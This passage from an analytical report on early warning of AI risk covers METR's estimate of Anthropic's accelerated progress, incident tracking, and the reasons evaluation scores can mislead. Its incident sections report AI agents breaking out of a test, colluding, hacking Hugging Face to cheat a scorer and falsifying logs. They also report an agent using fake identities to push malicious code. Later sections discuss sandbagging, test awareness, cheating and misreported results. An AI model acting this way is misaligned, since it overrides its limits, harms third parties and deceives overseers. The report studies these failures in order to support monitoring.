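On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside estimate so far. Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It also says that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

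METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR called its access "unprecedented" and said it included metrics from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's scores for them.

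The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models, which are unreleased. Those models continue the faster trend, which makes it less plausible that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. Someone could have made that case from the public models alone.

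The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, it leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions, including some about the distribution of task difficulty, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. All of them show some acceleration, so the direction is fairly secure, but a 10% increase would matter far less for warning times than a 190% increase.

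Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Part of Anthropic's later growth could also be a return to normal if it had an unusually slow period before October 2025. A government interested in the whole industry should therefore pay more attention to the 1.4 estimate, while the 1.9 estimate is more useful for judging what is happening inside Anthropic.

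METR's overall judgment also drew on interviews and internal data that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much it should add to the benchmark result.

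### How much of the gain came from AI

Progress could have sped up because Anthropic had more computers, more staff or better ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

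If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times that rate. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same 80% share means AI added less than a quarter of the old rate. Because AI's contribution depends on both estimates, it is less certain than either one.

AI made most of this contribution by helping people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The pace of progress can therefore double long before AI research is close to fully automated.

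Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson takes this as only slight evidence, because METR was not confident and the public cannot see its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. He thinks the assessment counts against the most extreme view of computing power, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The assessment does not test the more moderate view that computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, which Davidson still considers very plausible.

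The assessment surprised some experienced forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

Two other facts affect how much weight the assessment deserves. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so there is no outside evidence on whether safety work received a fair share of the gains. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work,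 which seems an adequate precaution.

### Why the companies' figures differ so much

Companies publish several figures that sound like measures of the same speed-up but measure different things. Chan and colleagues reported early in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

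| Quantity | Reported figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that AI writes | 50% at Google | Whether the company produces more code than before |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the earlier level at Anthropic | Whether the code is useful; all other research work |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | 12 times at Anthropic | Time spent waiting for experiments; errors of self-assessment |
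| Growth of the capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | How much of the change AI caused |

The share of code written by AI is the least informative of these measures. A 90% share could mean that a company produces ten times as much code as before while people write the same amount, or that total output is unchanged and people write a tenth of what they used to. The share also cannot rise above 100%, so it stops changing just when further automation matters most.

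Kwa has tried to convert the amount of code into research speed. In the simplest version of his model, if researchers spend a fraction β of their time coding and their code output rises by a factor *M*, their research output rises by

U = M^β.

With *M* at 8 and β at one half, *U* is about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with coding and that the new code is as useful as the old, although AI may write more lines to do the same job. If half the lines were padding, *M* would be 4 and *U* would be 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his model and conclusion.

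If each researcher becomes 2.8 times as productive, the company's overall progress speeds up by less than that, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, the overall speed-up is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean less than a doubling of research speed. This helps explain why, in April 2026, Anthropic described its overall gain as "well short" of a doubling even though its engineers were producing several times as much code as before.

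The result depends heavily on how much time researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa sets at half for simplicity. If the true figure was 30%, the same eightfold increase in code would speed up research by a factor of only 1.4. If it was 70%, the factor would be 2.2. A company could narrow this range using its old records of how researchers spent their time.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. She treats capability as the product of training computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, the figure is two and a half times. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses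 a range of two to three times.

Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Since computing power is limited, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly tenfold to account for diminishing returns, because a company that makes progress faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Every researcher would then get as much done in a day as they previously did in ten, which is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

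Cotra's figure is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but this is weak confirmation because the polls were informal, people are poor at judging their own speed, and Cotra considers substantially higher or lower values plausible. Under Kwa's formula, doubling research speed takes only about 3.5 times as much labour. Much of the difference arises because Cotra's figure is for a doubling of total capability growth, including the part that comes from training computing power, and because she allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Comparing two companies' speed-up figures therefore requires knowing which of these quantities each company means.

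The growth rate of capability matters most for warning, because it determines when models will reach a danger level. But a change in that rate becomes visible only after several models have come out. Code output and the number of experiments per researcher could give earlier signs. To measure how much AI contributes to them, a company could give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest, and compare how many experiments the two groups complete. Nobody would have to work without AI, which should avoid the problem that spoiled METR's trial. Each comparison would show only what the newest model added, but repeating it with every model would show whether that contribution was growing.

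## Signs from systems already in use

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do under conditions that evaluators choose, while incidents involve real networks and people who never agreed to take part. Incidents can therefore show some things that tests don't, such as whether a model's skill at hacking a simulated network carries over to a company with its own security team. They are also evidence of the model's propensities, though only for the conditions in which they happened.

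Evidence from systems already in use is better for showing that AI agents have a capability than for showing that they lack it. If agents break into a company, they have the ability to do so. If nobody reports a break-in, the agents may have been unable to do it, may not have tried, or may have succeeded unnoticed.

### Two threat models and twelve traces

*Signals in the Noise*, the June 2026 study of detection from public information, centres on two threat models. For the study, five researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce interviewed 14 experts from fields such as AI security, network defence, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation.

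In the first scenario, an agent escapes its developer and gathers resources. It might obtain extra computing power through ordinary-looking requests, copy itself to outside servers and pay for them with money it earns online. In the second scenario, an agent stays where an institution put it but gradually exceeds its role. In the study's example, a defence ministry's logistics system starts rerouting supplies on its own judgment and gives its supervisors reassuring explanations. The ministry discovers the problem only in wartime, when front-line positions run short.

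The second agent does not have to break in, because the institution has already given it access. An agent with such access needs little skill to do damage, as a case from December 2025 shows. A coding agent assigned a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The study also warns that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so detecting drift means monitoring the staff as well as the agent.

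The table lists the study's 12 observable traces, with its ratings in the last two columns.

| Trace | What it could show | Who could collect it | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | Misbehaviour in everyday use | Anyone | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | An agent pursuing something beyond its task | The agent's operators and customers | High | High |
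| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for others | Where a capable agent does its reasoning | Cloud companies, network operators | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an agent did | Concealment | Operators with access to logs | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Escape or self-copying | Cloud companies, regulators | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
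| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records | An institution drifting from its stated aims | Journalists, auditors, researchers | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | Agents acting in public; unofficial AI use | Anyone | High | Medium |
| Entries in AI incident databases | Known kinds of failure | Anyone | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security before deployment | Weak points an agent could use | Buyers, security firms | Medium | Medium |
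| Recurring habits in how agents set up servers and websites | Several accounts with one agent behind them | Security researchers | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions that bypass the usual people | An agent acting without approval | Operators | Medium | Medium |
| Nonstop activity at an inhuman pace | Software acting, not a person | Online platforms | Medium | Low |

The study prioritizes three methods, including collecting users' transcripts and looking for unexpected connections and copies, such as traffic to the companies that run models for others. Frontier models need large servers, which a few cloud companies operate, so an escaped agent would probably have to send its reasoning through one of them. The interviewees had the most confidence in this lead.

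The third is comparing what an agent reports with what it did. In one experiment the study describes, an agent publishing an iPhone app invented a phone number when it should have asked for one. Nobody noticed until researchers read the logs.

According to the study, outsiders can use transcripts, traffic and logs without privileged access. This is true of transcripts but much less true of the other two, because cloud companies see most of the relevant traffic and operators hold the logs. Traffic alone is also weak evidence, because many legitimate programs contact the same companies, and an agent running an open-weight model on its own hardware would not need to contact them at all.

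To confirm loss of control, investigators would have to establish that an AI system acted, that nobody told it to, and that the people responsible cannot stop it. Public information can help with the first, but the second requires the system's instructions, and the third requires knowing what its operators have tried in order to stop it. The study acknowledges that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. But they can reveal oddities and strengthen the case for access to private records.

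### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects transcripts on a large scale. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, looks for conversations with AI systems that users have posted on the social network X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method and its results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

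1. A search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with scheming or a shocked reaction, and that contained an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap AI model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the posts and their screenshots and scored them out of 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour that an ordinary error explained less well. There were 895 posts with at least that score.
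4. The researchers merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents.

The scoring seems reasonably reliable. On a sample of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The posts are less reliable, since users can fake a screenshot or mistake a bug for deception. Most of the incidents were minor or poorly documented. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

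In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this. Without the instructions, outsiders could not have ruled out that the owner had ordered the attack.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319. Posts about scheming rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so increased discussion of the subject does not explain the whole rise.

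Later figures are harder to interpret. The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) called July a record. But July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, while the 319 incidents in February and March came to 10 a day. Unless the Observatory has changed its method, incidents in July returned to their early spring level after a drop in June.

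### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared software service, and then to reach the internet.

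Three outside investigators from METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. These agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

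OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the shared service, which happens to erase the message board, and resumes testing |
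| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert about its own systems and connects it to Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the break-in, and almost eight weeks from the first internal sighting, to understand what its agents were doing. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

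Hugging Face noticed sooner because its AI system for sorting security alerts linked several suspicious signals. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company correctly concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack, but even with these detailed records it could not tell which model they used or trace them to their developer. An outsider with only public information would have known far less.

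OpenAI had a tool that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to this test. OpenAI estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the tool using what it learned from the incident.

The attack showed that success in simulated networks can carry over to a real company's systems. It also showed that groups of agents can do things that individual agents cannot. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could teach the group something useful. Wijk and colleagues judged that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones alone. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have underestimated the capabilities of the system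 OpenAI was running.

It is less clear whether the agents could have stayed in place once people were looking for them. Hugging Face removed them, but many of their runs had already ended by the morning of 12 July, so the removal was not a fair test.

The agents developed ways to make the record of their actions show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The agents' reasoning indicated that they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people, but the finding still matters a great deal for monitoring because investigators rely on the same records.

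### The British test of July 2026

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, a similar problem began at AISI. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

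In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert. By then the agents had been active for up to three days, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

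Nine of the 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. This suggests Mythos 5 was more prone to the behaviour, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public offers of help, accounts and files that later agents found and used.

Unlike in the persuasion experiments, the agent in this incident was trying to get a real person to take a harmful action. It failed, though AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped it. The incident is weaker evidence of what such models would do elsewhere, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI also could not determine to what extent the agent thought the people were part of the test.

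Both incidents resemble the first of Arcadia Impact's threat models, in which an agent gathers access and resources beyond its limits. In June, Arcadia Impact's study treated this as the more distant danger and suggested putting more of the early funding into detecting drift inside institutions. That advice looks weaker after July. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, placed the summer's incidents at level 2 of its warning scale in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

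### What a count of incidents measures

Published counts of AI incidents differ greatly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. The Observatory counted twice as many in July alone. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

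These sources count different things, and even a single event can be counted in several ways. The British test could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or 700. A count is useful for tracking a trend only if the unit stays the same.

The number of reported incidents, *N*, is the product of three quantities:

N = r × H × s,

where *r* is the true number of incidents per agent-hour, *H* is the number of hours that agents work, and *s* is the share of incidents that somebody reports. Only *r* describes how the agents behave. Here is an example with invented figures.

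| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 50 million | 200 million |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 1.5 |
| True rate per million if people report 5% in both months | 40 | 30 |
| True rate per million if reporting rises to 10% in July | 40 | 15 |
| True rate per million if reporting falls to 2% in July | 40 | 75 |

A newspaper could truthfully say that reported incidents had tripled, even though the number per agent-hour had fallen by a quarter. The true rate could have fallen by more than half if publicity had made people report more, or nearly doubled if agents had become better at hiding what they did. A falling rate would not necessarily mean less danger. If 5% of incidents were reported throughout, the true number would rise from 2,000 to 6,000, and any of them could cause serious harm.

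Attention may well have affected the Observatory's July figure, because news of the Hugging Face attack broke in the middle of that month and gave users a reason to look for similar behaviour and post about it. For the earlier period, Shaffer Shane and colleagues could compare incidents with general posts about scheming, and incidents still rose about three times as fast. But if people used agents three times as much by March as in October, the rate of incidents per agent-hour may not have risen.

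The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. The OECD reports that these incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share corrects for general interest in AI, but a surge of business stories about AI would lower the share even if agents behaved as before.

The risk per agent-hour can depend on how the agents are deployed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software. Suppose there are 2 incidents per million agent-hours in internal research and 0.02 in public products. If internal research grew from 1% to 5% of all agent-hours, the overall rate would triple even if the models didn't change.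 Companies should therefore report public use, internal use and testing separately.

Developers could avoid most of the reporting problem by checking a random sample of agent logs every month with the same monitoring method. At a rate of 40 incidents per million agent-hours, a sample of one million hours would contain 40, give or take 12. A sample of that size would be enough to notice a doubling of the rate, provided the monitor detected the incidents and the agents had not falsified the logs.

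Outsiders without access to logs can estimate the total number of incidents, including those they have missed, by comparing two lists. If one list has 300 incidents, another has 50, and 10 appear on both, the first list contains a fifth of the second. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, the total is about 1,500. This method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to appear on the other. In practice, famous incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

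The severity of incidents can be more informative than their number. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases but grades each by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how much it did to hide this. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The first confirmed case of either would be an important warning, however many minor incidents people reported that month.

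## Why a test result can mislead

Test scores can be too low or too high, even though they look more solid than incident counts because evaluators control the conditions. A score is too low if the evaluators failed to bring out what the model can do, or if the model deliberately underperformed. It is too high if the model had already seen the answers, cheated, or worked on tasks much tidier than real ones. For takeover risk, an underestimate is usually more dangerous because it delays the response, whereas an overestimate causes a false alarm.

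### Weak elicitation and short deadlines

The harness around a model can matter as much as the model itself. On SWE-bench, a public set of software repair tasks, AISI compared the strongest models in a basic harness with the strongest agents that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the basic harness did not match the best agents built on the previous generation, so an evaluator who used only that harness would have reported less capability than people could already get from older models. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether better harnesses now helped less or the test had become too easy.

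The number of attempts also changes the score. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and an evaluator could honestly report either figure. For a break-in, the 10% figure is the better guide if a single failure would alert the defenders, and the 65% figure is better if the attacker can fail without consequence. The choice of computing budget creates the same problem, as it did in AISI's simulated networks.

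Good elicitation takes time that evaluators may not have. A team with a one-week deadline could not have done the two weeks of harness work that raised a model's score in AISI's 2025 hacking tests, and would probably have published a lower score. Limited access to a model can also lower its score. A low score therefore means that the model failed with the tools, budget and amount of preparation used in that test, and evaluators should publish all three with the score.

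### Sandbagging, instructed and spontaneous

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. They can do badly on dangerous tasks while doing as well as usual on harmless ones, sometimes subtly enough that an automated monitor misses it. This is easier on complex tasks, where a deliberate error looks more like a genuine mistake. AISI confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could sandbag.

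Evidence that models deliberately underperform without instructions is much weaker. By December 2025, AISI had used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and had found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently.

If a monitor that would catch every case finds none in 2,700 transcripts, the true rate is below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of transcripts.) If the monitor would catch only one case in ten, the limit rises to 1.1%. Even if the average rate is very low, a model could be underperforming only on the few tests that determine whether its developer may release it.

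AISI also tried to detect sandbagging that it had induced. With small models, classifiers that read the model's internal activity worked well on both easy and difficult tasks, while monitors that read its text got worse as tasks became harder. With a larger model on a more complex task, both methods became less accurate. Models that AISI had trained to imitate a weaker model were harder to detect than models it had told to underperform.

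The search of 2,700 transcripts is a year old and covers no model released in 2026. The most recent figure comes from Huang and colleagues' study, where the average score on the sandbagging tasks was 0.18 out of 1. That is low, but a score on laboratory tasks does not establish how often models hold back in real evaluations. Treating most failures as genuine is still reasonable, but less so for a model that often recognizes when it is being tested.

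### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else. But because the rate is so high, evaluators can no longer assume that the model took the situation to be real.

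Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, it will misbehave in only 2% of them. Evaluators would see almost no misbehavior from a model that misbehaves half the time in ordinary use.

Conclusions about ability are more reliable, because a model that succeeds without cheating has shown it can do the task, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Failure is weaker evidence of inability if the model recognized the test, because it could then have failed deliberately.

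Uncertainty about models' behaviour already affects how people interpret better test results. In one of OpenAI's tests, the rate at which models went beyond the authorized target fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. After the July incident at AISI, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had become more aware of being evaluated.

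Evaluators could try to tell whether a model has really improved or is behaving better because it suspects a test by making the same scenario more realistic in stages. If the model behaves worse as it becomes less suspicious, at least some of the improvement came from its awareness of the test. Comparing test results with logs from ordinary use would also help. Without such evidence, better behaviour could have either explanation. METR (2026) wrote in June that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

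Bad behaviour is still evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. This seems right, since a model that too readily concludes that people are simulated could harm real people.

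### Cheating

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the institute used an automated monitor to look for rule-breaking in its hacking tests. The models were supposed to hack, but only within set limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tried to exceed those limits. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the scoring software for the answer.

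AISI had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

When asked about the cheating afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and, as far as it knows, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

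METR had a harder time with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
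| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest and lowest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 16 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time. In the earlier hypothetical, where the warning level is 40 hours and the danger level is 160, the scoring rule alone would determine whether the model was below the warning level, between the two levels, or past the danger level.

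None of the rules for scoring cheating is clearly correct. Counting it as failure is too harsh when the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with programming it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, which would look like a pause in OpenAI's progress on a chart.

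METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and further benchmark scores from OpenAI. This was probably the best judgment available, but relying on the trend is a problem for early warning, because evaluators who use the old trend to decide which reading to believe cannot then use that reading to detect a change in the trend.

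Cheating can also reveal ability. When a model extracts hidden code during a programming test, this is good evidence that it can find and exploit weaknesses in the system around it, though poor evidence that it can write software. Evaluators should therefore exclude the result from the programming score and record it in an assessment of hacking skill.

### Leaked answers and tidy tasks

If test questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can remember solutions instead of working them out. Suppose a fifth of the tasks have leaked, and a model solves all of those but only half of the others. It scores 60%, although its real success rate is 50%. Developers may also train specifically for a well-known test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a student to the SAT. Keeping tasks secret helps, as does comparing scores on old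 tasks with scores on new ones of similar difficulty. A model that does much better on the old tasks has probably seen them.

Users of a test often can't tell how sound it is. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and did not have enough information about the other four.

Even an honest score on a sound test can overstate how well a model would do at work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes running an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Automatic tests can check whether code runs, but a reviewer also cares whether colleagues can understand and maintain it.

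Epoch AI tested this difference on its own work. It gave six models tasks that its staff regularly do, and people graded the output by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, reports that none of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capability index. The index therefore did not show a difference that would matter a lot to anyone choosing between them for this work.

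Each percentage is the share of items on a grading list that a model met, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way there, because it may have met only the easier items. In an earlier round in October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent that misreads its own mistakes like this would also struggle with a long covert plan, where nobody else would correct it.

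The finding that no model met the standard on any task is less absolute than it sounds. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators drop each task once models master it, the remaining test will always show models failing. Evaluators should record how many tasks they have dropped, because that number also measures progress. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organization, so other kinds of work could give quite different results.

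A low score on real work can also rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Tidy benchmarks overstate how much of this work AI can do, but they correctly show that AI is getting better at it quickly.

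### How errors bend a trend

A constant proportional error leaves the doubling time intact, as with METR's human times. An error that changes with capability is worse, because

measured growth = true growth + growth of the measurement factor,

where the measurement factor is the measured horizon divided by the true one, and all three terms are in doublings per month. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, or 0.25 doublings a month. If models get better at hiding their ability, so that the measurement factor halves every eight months, the measured growth is 0.25 − 0.125, or 0.125 doublings a month. The horizon then seems to double only every eight months.

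| Month | True horizon | Measured, if evaluators always find half | Measured, if the share they find halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 20 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| 8 | 40 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 | 80 hours | 40 hours | 28 hours |
| 16 | 160 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours |

If the warning threshold is 40 hours and danger begins at 160, perfect measurement gives eight months of warning. The constant error cuts this to four months, even though the measured slope is right. With the growing error, the warning comes in month 16, just as the danger begins. If capability had previously doubled every eight months, the growing error would also hide the acceleration, and analysts would see the old trend continue.

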